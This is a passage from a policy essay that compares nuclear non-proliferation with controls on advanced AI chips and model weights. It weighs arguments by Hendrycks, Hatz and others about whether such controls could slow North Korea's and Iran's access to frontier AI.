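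One part of their strategy concerns the great powers. They expect each to hold back from an attempt at dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Another part is about making the United States more competitive. The part that applies to North Korea and Iran is non-proliferation:

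- Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They would track where the chips go, inspect the sites that hold them and use cameras to watch for diversion.
- Companies would guard model weights as governments guard weapons secrets.
- Developers would build safeguards into their models so that customers couldn't use them for attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could protect model weights from a superpower. But a company that could not keep out China's best hackers might still keep out North Korea's.

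Open-weight models are a much larger gap in the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that nobody can take back weights once a company has published them. As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which American security rules don't cover. Even perfect security at American laboratories would not keep these models from North Korea.

The AI Frontiers essay objects to using nuclear controls as a model for AI. It describes the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The essay argues that chips do not meet this condition because smugglers move them, competitors will eventually make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. It also argues that AI is not a weapon, and recommends standards bodies, such as the one that sets international civil aviation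 rules, instead of an IAEA for AI.

The objection is right about the long run, but it overstates how tight the nuclear system was. The cartel of nuclear suppliers also leaked, as Khan's European suppliers showed, but its controls still caused some delay. The essay's remedy also does little about North Korea. Standards bodies work because airlines and manufacturers want other countries to trust them, and a government that steals from foreign cryptocurrency exchanges has already given up on being trusted.

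Hatz defends the comparison in a different way. She accepts most of the differences that critics list, including those that Sastry and colleagues found between uranium and compute: chips emit no detectable radiation, and publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. But she argues that people can still get from the comparison precise terms for discussing strategy, warnings about policies that failed and encouragement to consider ambitious ones. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a convincing defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect nuclear-style controls to succeed.

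*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's CISAC, makes the narrower criticism that comparing AI to a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race. The warning also applies to sanctioned states. North Korea already uses AI, so it is more useful to ask which abilities it will have, and how long after everyone else, than whether it will "get" AI.

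### Which lessons for prevention survive?

Both sides of the argument accept that controls delay the spread of a technology. Hendrycks and colleagues say that non-proliferation delays the spread of AI but doesn't stop it permanently, and AI Frontiers says that export controls provide time before competitors catch up. Althaus and colleagues go further and say that controls on uranium are why only nine states have nuclear weapons. The small number is weak evidence by itself that the controls worked, because most states never tried to build a bomb and some that tried were badly run.

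Chip controls could keep North Korea and Iran from training frontier models for many years, since neither can make the chips or easily hide 100,000 of them. The controls may delay their use of free models by only months. Even that delay is useful if software companies use it to repair weaknesses that the next free model could exploit. The nuclear precedent for how governments use such time is discouraging, since the eight-year freeze on North Korea's plutonium ended without a lasting settlement.

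The lesson from the nuclear record that applies best to AI is that suppliers matter most. Khan's network did more for Iran's enrichment programme than any theft by Iranian spies. The important suppliers of AI are now the companies that publish strong models and the few that make advanced chips. They operate openly and lawfully, which makes them easier to find than Khan's workshops but harder to stop. They are also harder to stop because millions of harmless users benefit from what they publish.

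Any agreement about free models would need China. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers saw an interest in limiting the spread of the bomb. They contrast the treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve America's lead. China would probably see an American request to stop publishing models as a similar attempt. But China also has reason to worry, because North Korean hackers have already robbed Chinese companies.

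PRCP argues that clubs of exporters need a broader political agreement behind them, like the NPT, under which states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz also describes, would be a similar bargain. Its members would regulate frontier models at home, share the benefits of AI and withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. This might persuade potential suppliers to comply. It would be less likely to restrain North Korea, which joined the NPT, benefited from it and then withdrew.

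One lesson of the nuclear record is that inspections must continue, because outsiders knew most about North Korea and Iran when inspectors were there and lost much of that knowledge each time they left. AI has no inspection system, so somebody would have to create one. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks that if inspectors concentrate on hardware, checking an AI agreement could become about as hard as checks that nuclear inspectors have managed before. That seems plausible for large training sites, but much less so for 50 servers in a basement, and it is hopeless for copied model weights.

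North Korea would not admit AI inspectors, so they would have to check chips at distributors and foreign data centres, before the chips reached the country. They could also check how well laboratories protect their model weights.

**Attacks can make weapons programmes harder to monitor.** Israel's attack on Osirak pushed Saddam Hussein towards a secret programme, and the bombing of Iran ended nearly all inspection there. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how attacks on AI projects could escalate from covert interference to strikes on data centres. They cite Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotage, but it is a weak precedent for lasting damage because Iran's enrichment soon recovered.

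Force would probably work better against AI training than it did against enrichment, because a large data centre needs so much power and cooling. Force would work much worse against a state that only runs models. The 2025 strikes could at least bury Iran's limited stock of uranium, but even if an air force destroyed every server it could find, the attacked state could download the same model again.
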